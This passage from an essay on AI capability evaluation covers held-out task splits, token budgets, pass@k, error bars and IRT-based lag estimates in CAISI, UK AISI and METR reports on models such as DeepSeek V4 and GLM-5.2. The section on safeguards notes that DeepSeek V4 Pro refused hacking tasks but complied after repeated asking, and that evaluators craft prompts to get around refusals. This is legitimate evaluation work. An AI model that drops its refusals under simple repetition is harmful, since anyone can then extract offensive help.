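One part of the method does transfer. Evaluators should not tune a model on the tasks they use for the final score. The Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation", and it points to UK AISI's protocol for a remedy that divides the tasks into three separate sets. With 100 program repair tasks, the procedure might go like this:

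1. The evaluator picks 4 tasks to explore (the advice is 2 to 5), runs the model on them and reads everything it does. This is enough to discover that a tool is broken or that the model misunderstands the instructions.
2. The evaluator tunes on 72 tasks (the advice is 70–80%), trying different prompts, tools and reasoning settings and recording each change.
3. The evaluator freezes the settings, runs the model on the remaining 24 tasks (the advice is 20–30%), and reports only that score. Nobody looks at these tasks before then.

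Now suppose the evaluator skips the split, tries 20 prompts on all 100 tasks and reports the best result. Suppose also that the choice of prompt makes no difference, and that the model has a 50% chance of solving each task. Each run will score about 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The best of 20 such runs will average about 59%, or about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The extra nine points are due to luck, and the winning prompt would average 50% again on 100 fresh tasks.

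The split removes this error. On the 72 tuning tasks, the best of the 20 prompts would look even better, at about 61%, because scores on smaller sets vary more. On the 24 untouched tasks, the same prompt would average 50%. But a score from only 24 tasks is less precise. A single run has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the evaluator could easily get 40% or 60%.

Luck is only part of the problem, because evaluators also read the failures and write fixes for them. If ten of the 100 programs use an unusual configuration file, a sentence in the prompt explaining that file might raise the score from 50% to 60%. It would do almost nothing for new programs, because few of them use such a file. Another sentence, telling the model to run the program before submitting a repair, might also add ten points, and that gain would carry over to new programs. The two sentences would raise the score equally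 on the tasks used for tuning, but their effects would differ on the untouched set.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, as the Network says in a footnote. The number of tasks available for exploration and tuning matters more, so a benchmark with thousands of tasks does not need 70% of them for tuning. Small suites are harder to split. UK AISI often uses a set of 70 hacking tasks, and holding out a fifth to a third of them would leave between 14 and 23 for the final score. A test with only one long task cannot be split, so the tuning has to happen on something else. A score on the held-out part of a public benchmark also can't be compared directly with published scores for the whole benchmark.

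METR (2024) gave similar advice two years before the Network did, recommending a development set for tuning and a separate set for the test. It also added a rule that distinguishes "spurious" failures in the final run from real ones. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator may patch it, fix the cause and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Real failures stay in the score, even if a better prompt might easily fix them. The rule is practical because a crashed tool doesn't show that a model cannot program. But it gives evaluators some discretion after they see the results, and a generous evaluator could classify many failures as spurious. Publishing a list of the patched runs would let readers check those classifications.

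### CAISI's settings for DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with settings suited more to comparing it with other models than to finding its limits. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for temperature, input and output length, and the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before every task), and it set the model's thinking to maximum. CAISI also checked its setup against DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score. The Network recommends this kind of check because a faulty installation can make a model worse without anyone noticing.

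The check covers only part of the setup because GPQA-Diamond is a set of questions and answers. A matching score is good evidence that the model was running properly, but very little evidence that the agent software suited it. For tasks that need tools, CAISI used the standard ReAct agent in UK AISI's Inspect software. In a ReAct loop, the model reasons about what to do, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result, and repeats. CAISI gave each model 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and 1 million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Weighted tokens are CAISI's own unit, so these limits cannot be compared directly with the total tokens that UK AISI counts.

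CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in system prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. It used the same scaffold and budget for all models so that their scores would be comparable. DeepSeek V4's 74% and GPT-5.5's 81% are therefore better evidence of the gap between the two models than of the best either could do.

Even the gap between models is uncertain, because a common setup can suit one model better than another. A plain ReAct agent might hold back a model that learned to program with its developer's own tools more than it would a rival. CAISI's write-up includes no run with a second scaffold or a larger budget, so readers can't tell how much the setup mattered. This uncertainty matters most for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, two of the three benchmarks behind DeepSeek V4's poor result.

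*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. UK AISI tested the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. UK AISI did no tuning specific to the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. When it raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used its full suite of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model. At least on these tasks, the smaller budget was enough to match each open-weight model with the right closed model, though it was too small to show what the models could do.

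### How far success rises with the budget

| Evaluator | Test | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | SWE-Bench Verified | 500,000 weighted tokens |
| CAISI | PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1 million weighted tokens |
| METR | Agent tasks, most DeepSeek and Qwen models | 2 million tokens |
| METR | Agent tasks, the two DeepSeek-R1 models | 8 million tokens |
| UK AISI | Hacking tasks, comparison of open and closed models | 2.5 million tokens |
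| UK AISI | Harder hacking tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 50 million tokens |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones, a simulated network | 100 million tokens |

The last two rows come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so UK AISI expected it to do better with more. No model has finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

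Large token budgets used to make little difference, because models lost track of what they were doing and got stuck. That changed with the models of November 2025, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study with Irregular. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds four points, going from 25 million to 50 million also adds about four, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens.

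An average run with the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. Even an office as small as CAISI could afford that for the few models whose results matter most, though perhaps not for every model and every benchmark.

Hacking may be a special case, since a model can usually tell whether its attack worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five benchmarks from other fields. It gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models the same ReAct scaffold and 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit new answers up to 999 times. In half of the runs they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the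 other half only that it had been saved.

The gains were uneven. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, going from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 12 points on average. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million also added 12 points, but that figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, barely changed. The two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, gained about 1 point or less.

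UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks. This differs from the last result mostly because the two studies measured from different starting points. UK AISI started at 1 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues started at the top of the range that other evaluators already use, about 7 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the gain from extra tokens comes before that point, so the 25% figure is more relevant to an evaluator with a low token limit.

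Some of the benefit also came from allowing repeated answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when models were told whether they were right, but 9 when they were not. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a patient who got only the final answer would not benefit from the earlier one.

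### Safeguards, repeated attempts and developers' own tests

Whether to switch off the safeguards also depends on the question being asked. Testing with them on measures what a member of the public could get from the product, while testing with them off measures what someone could do after breaking them. UK AISI argued in October 2024 that evaluators need to be able to do both, and to fine-tune the model (train it a little further). For an open-weight model, the relevant result is the one without safeguards, because anyone with the files can remove them. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but it complied after being asked a few more times.

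For closed models, evaluators depend on the developer. The cleanest solution is a "helpful-only" version, which the developer trains to follow instructions but not to refuse. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, says they should at least share such a version with outside evaluators and turn off the filters around it. Without one, evaluators have to find prompts that get around the refusals, so the score partly measures their skill at prompting. The Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, why, and how they tried to bypass them.

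The number of attempts can matter just as much. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines pass@k as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt has an expected pass@1 of 20% and an expected pass@5 of 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

Pass@5 is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can try an exploit five times and see at once whether it works, but it overstates how useful a model is to someone who can't tell the good answer from the four bad ones. Best-of-n, a related method, accounts for this because someone or something must choose one of the n answers. In 2025, UK AISI's researchers described pass@k as the main statistic in the institute's tests of unreleased models. Yet the institute's headline figure for Mythos Preview, 73% on expert-level hacking tasks, is an average over attempts,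 so a reader who took it for a pass@5 score would underrate the model.

A developer can combine several methods in one evaluation: testing a helpful-only version, building a scaffold around its own model and counting the best of several attempts. It can also train the model further on similar tasks, which the checklist suggests as an extra. These methods make sense when the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability, since a high score is then bad news that the developer has good reason to take seriously. The same score is misleading in a sales comparison with a rival that had one attempt and a plain agent. Readers of a system card can tell which kind of score they are looking at only if the card gives the model version, the state of the safeguards, the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts.

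It is easy to forget which version of a model was tested, and versions with the same name can perform differently. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier one could not complete the institute's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, while the later one became the first model to complete both networks.

METR's approach is somewhere between the developers' and CAISI's. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) treats elicitation as changing the scaffold to give an agent its best chance on the tasks, and METR kept 69 tasks aside for the test. In a later evaluation of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each. It listed this as a limitation, since it had spent longer on some earlier models and a better scaffold might exist. This disclosure is useful because token limits and temperatures describe the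 final setup but don't show how hard the evaluator looked for a better one. CAISI's write-up on DeepSeek V4 gives the settings but no estimate of the effort.

METR also gave the models different budgets, with 8 million tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and its update and 2 million for the rest. Its preliminary analysis suggested that more tokens would not have helped any of them much, apart from one Qwen model that METR could not run reliably at a higher limit. Equal budgets matter while results are still improving with more tokens, but after that the extra tokens are a waste of money.

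### When equal treatment misleads

Testing every model with the same setup understates some models' abilities more than others'. UK AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low token limit hides more of their ability and makes progress look slower. For models released in the year before its mid-2026 study, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

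UK AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for its long-running series. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute does so to keep results comparable, and because the newest models succeed so often without the limit that it cannot calculate a time horizon. The second reason means that the limit is now partly making up for tasks that have become too easy.

Heavy tuning causes the opposite problem. If a team spends a month on one model and a day on another, the difference between their scores includes the difference in effort, and nobody knows how to subtract it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and even after a month of work, a low score can mean that the evaluators missed something the model can do.

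McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over a range of budgets and comparing models at matching points on it. This would help with both problems, because readers could see the gap at a modest budget and whether either model was still improving at the largest one. CAISI could do this for its agent benchmarks with little extra work, because a long run already contains the results for every shorter limit. But a curve would not correct for unequal effort on prompts and scaffolds. To address that, an evaluator can publish two scores for each model, one from a common setup and one from a tuned setup, along with the hours spent on tuning.

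Comparing models on equal budgets can give different results depending on whether the evaluator matches tokens or money. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would buy one attempt with Opus or about 70 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind on The Last Ones, and 70 attempts might all stall at the same step. But on a shorter task that it solves one time in ten, 70 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

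## Uncertainty and the combining of scores

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) gave the model a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets towards a working attack. The 0.9 is a standard error, so the 95% interval runs from about 19.6 to 23.2. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, which is above that interval. The setup may have changed, or the first interval may have been too narrow. To judge, a reader would need to know which sources of variation the standard error was meant to include.

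### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all the questions that could have been in it.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 program repair tasks, and a model solves 50 of them every time and the other 50 never. Every run gives 50%, so the model's benchmark accuracy is 50% with no run-to-run error. But another 100 tasks of the same sort might include 44 that the model can solve, or 57. The task scores are all 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error is 0.5/√100, or 5 points. The 95% interval for generalized accuracy is 1.96 times that, about 10 points either way. More runs won't narrow this interval, but quadrupling the number of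 tasks would halve its width.

A second model has a 50% chance of passing each task. One run of each task also gives a score of about 50%, give or take 10 points, but here the error comes entirely from luck within the run. Ten runs of each task would shrink both intervals to about ±3 points. An evaluator who runs each task once cannot tell the two models apart.

Let B be the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. With n tasks and K runs of each, the squared standard error is W/(nK) for benchmark accuracy and (B + W/K)/n for generalized accuracy. Extra runs of each task reduce the W term in both formulas but leave B/n unchanged.

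The usual shortcut estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n. NIST finds that the resulting confidence interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Most readers want generalized accuracy, since a buyer's own programs will not be in the benchmark.

Generalized accuracy requires a population of questions to generalize to, but benchmark developers rarely draw their questions at random from one. GPQA-Diamond keeps only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. An interval around a GPQA-Diamond score therefore applies only to questions that would have passed the same filter, a much narrower group than hard science questions in general.

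### What a mixed model adds

NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the chance p that model i answers question j correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βᵢ + rⱼ

The left side is the log-odds of success. On the right, α is a baseline, βᵢ is the effect of the model, and rⱼ is the effect of the question, positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. The question effects are called "random" because the evaluator treats them as draws from a bell curve and estimates its width. The evaluator then averages p over the whole curve to get generalized accuracy.

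The averaging can change a score by several percentage points. A model with log-odds of 1 on a question of typical difficulty answers it correctly 73% of the time, but if the question effects have a standard deviation of 2, its average over all questions is only about 65%. Harder questions lower the average more than easier ones raise it, because accuracy has less room to rise from 73% than to fall.

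Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and their co-authors tried the method on simulated data and on their 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averages and had narrower intervals.

Evaluators can also use a mixed model to learn about the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (questions about whether arguments are valid). But results on Penguins in a Table varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. Evaluators would therefore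 gain most from extra runs on Formal Fallacies and from extra questions on Penguins in a Table.

The extra precision depends on the statistical model's assumptions. In the simple version above, the question effects have to follow a bell curve, and the AI model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others would fit that assumption poorly. A hard question must also be harder for every AI model by the same amount in log-odds. Once ability and difficulty are accounted for, success on one question should not help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this last assumption can fail even for AI models with no memory between questions, because two questions may both depend on some other skill. NIST acknowledges that mixed models require more assumptions than simple averages do, and says they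 also offer some ways to check them.

According to *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, mixed-effects models are already the standard technique in defence testing for data that come in groups, such as several trials on the same day. A few AI researchers use them too. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) fitted one to yes/no answers about 200 scientific papers and found no evidence that four of the AI models it tested differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

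### CAISI's own error bars

CAISI's July report gives a standard error for nearly every score, an improvement on the May report on DeepSeek V4, which gave none for individual benchmark scores. The July report does not give the formula or the number of runs, but readers can reconstruct them from the printed figures.

GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 ± 2.7 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 challenges. The textbook formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives the same 2.7 if each challenge is attempted once. By the reasoning of NIST AI 800-3, this is a fair standard error for generalized accuracy.

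PUMaC 2024, one of the mathematics competitions, has 55 problems. For GPT-5.5's score of 96.4%, the same formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but CAISI reports 1.3. The reported errors for all five models in the table are consistent with counting four attempts at each problem as 220 different problems. This makes the errors too small for generalized accuracy and, if anything, too large for benchmark accuracy. For example, suppose a model always solves half of 100 tasks and never solves the rest. Analysing four runs this way would give a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct value is 0 for benchmark accuracy and 5 for generalized accuracy.

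ExploitBench looks worse. It has 41 software vulnerabilities, with up to 16 "flags" to capture on each. The printed errors match 41 × 16 flags over three runs, treated as 1,968 independent results. But the results are not independent, because the flags are steps towards a full exploit and a model that gets stuck early tends to miss all the later ones. If this reconstruction is right, the ± 0.9 for GLM-5.2 was too small even for a repeat on the same vulnerabilities, and the 24% result two weeks later is less surprising.

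The table also gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME-2025. The formula always gives zero error for a perfect score, but a model that solves all 30 problems in a test could plausibly fail up to about 10% of similar problems.

Anthropic's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives equations for standard errors that hold in large samples. In the talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a statistician calls the paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and recommends generalized linear models, which statisticians have had for half a century. NIST AI 800-3 later took the same approach. CAISI staff helped write that report, but their colleagues' error bars from five months later look like the kind in Anthropic's paper.

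### One scale for many benchmarks

CAISI summarised DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in one number, 800 ± 28, using item response theory (IRT), a method psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together, so getting a hard question right counts as evidence of greater ability.

CAISI uses the simplest version, with one parameter per question:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

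Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that adding the same amount to every θ and δ leaves the predicted success rates unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and only differences are meaningful.

This equation is nearly the same as the mixed model's, with θ in place of α + βᵢ and −δ in place of rⱼ, so the guidance and CAISI's practice agree closely here. The main difference in use is that NIST AI 800-3 analyses each benchmark separately, whereas CAISI pooled 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

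Pooling works even when some results are missing. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2 because its run had technical problems, but it still gets an overall ability of 749 ± 46. CAISI also used IRT to fill in DeepSeek V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond. In principle, this method estimates the difficulty of the untested challenges from the other models' results, then uses DeepSeek V4's estimated ability to predict how many it would solve. The resulting score of 32% isn't evidence that the scale fits, because the calculation assumed that it does.

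CAISI scales its scores to resemble chess ratings, so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points, 460 more than DeepSeek V4, so its odds of success on any task should be 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1:1, so GPT-5.5's should be about 14:1, which is a success rate of about 93%. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

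The 93% does not apply to a whole benchmark. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on PortBench and 46% on ARC-AGI-2, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and 79%. A benchmark score near 50% can come from many tasks that a model almost always solves and many that it almost never solves, and a moderately better model gains little on either. The same averaging effect turned 73% into 65% above.

CAISI gives equal weight to each domain, and to each benchmark within a domain. This stops a benchmark with thousands of easy questions from dominating the overall score, but it makes some individual tasks very influential. If the score used only the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek V4 table, each of the 30 problems in OTIS-AIME-2025 would count about as much as 11 of the 489 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified.

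### From a score to a lag in months

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It then draws one straight line for the United States and one for China, each through the models that set a new record for their country. The lag is the horizontal distance on the plot, meaning how much earlier an American model reached the same ability. For DeepSeek V4, the lag is eight months, measured from GPT-5, and the two lines are also about eight months apart.

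The published figures allow a rough conversion between points and months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If GPT-5 was at about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in eight months, or 57 a month. At that rate, the ± 28 on DeepSeek V4's ability equals about two weeks of progress. If the endpoint is instead Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 999 points in February 2026, the rate is about 33 a month and ± 28 equals most of a month.

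CAISI puts no interval on its eight-month estimate of the lag. The ± 28 on DeepSeek V4's estimated ability might suggest a margin of one month, but it can hardly include the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on one of the nine benchmarks and matches it on another, so a different nine could easily have changed the estimate by far more than 28.

In its July report, CAISI shades a 95% Working–Hotelling band around each trend line. The band covers uncertainty about the whole line, so at that confidence level the data rule out any straight line that leaves the band at any point. The calculation assumes that progress has been linear since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that the benchmarks are the right ones. The report does not convert the band into a range of months.

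UK AISI estimates an open-weight model's lag by finding the earlier closed model with the most similar performance and counting the months between their releases. This doesn't require a common scale. It found that GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short hacking tasks, where it matched Opus 4.6, and just under 7 months behind on simulated networks, where it matched Opus 4.5. Matching is easier to explain than IRT and makes fewer assumptions, but its precision is limited by the gaps between closed-model releases.

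### Whether one scale fits

Ability is not a single quantity, so a model can match different rivals in different domains. CAISI fitted one scale to all domains and another to cyber alone. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June 2026, is level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on the overall scale and with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the cyber scale. It is therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

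Even within cyber, a single scale fits the scores unevenly. Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench but trailed it by 66% to 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The second difference may be chance, but a single cyber scale that reflected Mythos Preview's big lead on ExploitBench would predict some lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond too.

Similarly, Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, so it should have about three times the odds of success on every task. But DeepSeek V4 scored slightly higher on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics competitions. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but together they suggest that DeepSeek V4 is roughly equal to Opus in science and mathematics and well behind it elsewhere, which an overall score of 800 cannot show.

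An IRT program will return a single scale whether or not one exists. *Microstate Response Model* (2026), a study that uses PISA school test data, explains that a one-dimensional model finds whichever path through the various abilities the test best supports. A different mix of questions would support a different path. CAISI sets this mix by choosing the domains and weighting them equally.

There is also good evidence for something like general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that the index's creators describe their method as similar in spirit to IRT. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared this index with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.934 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962). Two very different methods therefore rank models in much the same order.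 Some of that agreement is to be expected, because any sensible test will put a 2026 model above a 2023 one. The correlation is weaker evidence of agreement about two rivals released in the same month, which is the comparison that matters for a lag.

CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, but neither report shows the predictions. A second parameter would account for some tasks separating strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. A third would account for lucky guesses, which matter on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA-Diamond. Neither addition would fix the problem of combining several abilities into one score, but publishing a score for each domain beside the overall one would. CAISI already does this for cyber.

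### UK AISI's hierarchical models

UK AISI published its statistical method nine months before NIST AI 800-3. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software for hierarchical Bayesian analysis built on the same log-odds equation. "Hierarchical" refers to how the data are structured, with attempts belonging to tasks, tasks to subdomains and subdomains to domains.

The main benefit of a hierarchical analysis is partial pooling. UK AISI's set of 70 hacking tasks has 25 at apprentice level but only 8 at expert level. If a model solves 6 of the 8, a plain average gives 75%, with a huge margin of error. A hierarchical analysis also considers how the model did on the other levels and how much the levels usually differ, and moves the 75% towards what those results would suggest. The adjustment is larger when there are fewer expert tasks. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the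 approach for tests with fewer than 20 data points, which are common because one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

In return, the evaluator must choose a prior, a statement of which values were plausible before the test. With only 8 tasks, that choice can visibly affect the answer. The result is a credible interval. Given the model and the prior, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies inside it, which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval.

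Bayesian analysis is useful for safety thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer that becomes concerned once a model scores above 25% on a benchmark. It makes little sense to call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. With a Bayesian analysis, the developer could instead estimate, for example, a 48% chance that the model is above the threshold, and could decide in advance what chance it will accept. Luettgau and colleagues criticise the point thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, including Anthropic's, for leaving out this uncertainty.

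UK AISI's public comparison of open and closed models shows less of this. For the simulated network, AISI shades the range from the worst to the best of ten runs. A new run would fall inside that range about 82% of the time (9/11), so the range is a reasonable guide to what one attempt might do, but it is not a confidence interval for the model's average.

### METR's wide intervals

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimates it with

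p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h the model's horizon and β how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. This is a relative of CAISI's equation, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. CAISI infers difficulty from the models' own results, while METR fixes it in advance with a stopwatch. That gives METR a unit that anyone can understand, provided that human time is a good guide to what models find hard.

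METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. The software draws a random sample, with replacement, from about 80 families of similar tasks, then from the tasks in each family, then from the attempts at each task. It refits the curve, repeats both steps many times and takes the middle 95% of the estimates. The interval therefore reflects both random variation between attempts and the choice of tasks, so it is closer to an interval for generalized accuracy than to one for benchmark accuracy.

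The uncertainty in time-horizon estimates is also very large. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and wrote in a note on the method's limitations that "we mean those error bars" (METR, 2026). When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take at least 8 hours, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The interval widened again as models improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty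 and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Even these intervals omit some sources of uncertainty. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. It also estimated that one person's time on a task is often off by a factor of up to three. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time, which is what most people take from METR's chart, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

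Two other critiques question human completion time as a measure of task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's horizon describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but harder tasks lower the average success rate, as in the mixed model.

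METR can rank models despite wide intervals because every model faces the same tasks. For example, a second model might always solve the same 50 of 100 tasks as the model described earlier, plus 10 more. Their separate intervals, 40–60% and 50–70%, overlap. But the second model solves all 10 tasks on which they differ, and a task-by-task comparison gives a gap of 10 percentage points, plus or minus 6. Readers who compare two error bars on a chart will often miss real differences of this kind.

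### Which headline results have an interval

Uncertainty intervals are still rare in research. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Evaluators outside universities do better, at least for single scores. The third-party evaluator Vals AI, for example, puts a ± beside each score on its *GLM 5.2* results page. Z.ai, the model's developer, described GLM-5.2 as "roughly positioned between" Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as a coding model, and the passage that CAISI quotes gives no margin.

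| Headline result | Interval | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability is 800 | ± 28 (95%) | The estimate on CAISI's scale, apparently without the choice of benchmarks |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by about 8 months | None | |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 is similar to GPT-5.2 overall | None for the match | |
| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 scores 32% on ExploitBench | 95% bars on a chart | Calculation not given |
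| AISI: open models lag by 4 to 7 months in cyber | None | The range comes from different models and kinds of test |
| Cotra, for METR's suite: Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon | 5.3 to 66 hours (95%) | Choice of tasks and luck of the runs |
| Vals AI: GLM-5.2 scores 65.02% on its index | ± 1.42 | Not stated beside the score |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.2 falls between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | None | |

Four of the eight figures have an interval, and each of those measures a single model. The other four compare models, and two of them are the lags in months that politicians and journalists are most likely to repeat. CAISI could calculate an interval for its lag from data it already holds. It would resample benchmarks and tasks, as METR does, then refit the scale and recalculate the lag each time. People outside CAISI can't currently tell whether the interval would be narrow or as wide as, say, 3 to 14 months.

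Each table needs to define its ± sign. In CAISI's May table the sign marks a 95% interval, but in the July table it marks one standard error, so the same uncertainty looks about half as large in July. When another AI model grades the answers, as on FrontierScience in CAISI's July report, neither kind of interval accounts for the grader's mistakes unless someone has checked a sample by hand.

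## Testing agents

An error bar is calculated as if every pass and failure were valid, which is usually fine for multiple-choice questions. But an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can fail because a tool was missing or pass because it found the answer online, and the score doesn't show why. So people who test agents spend much of their time finding out what happened in each run.

### What else affects the score

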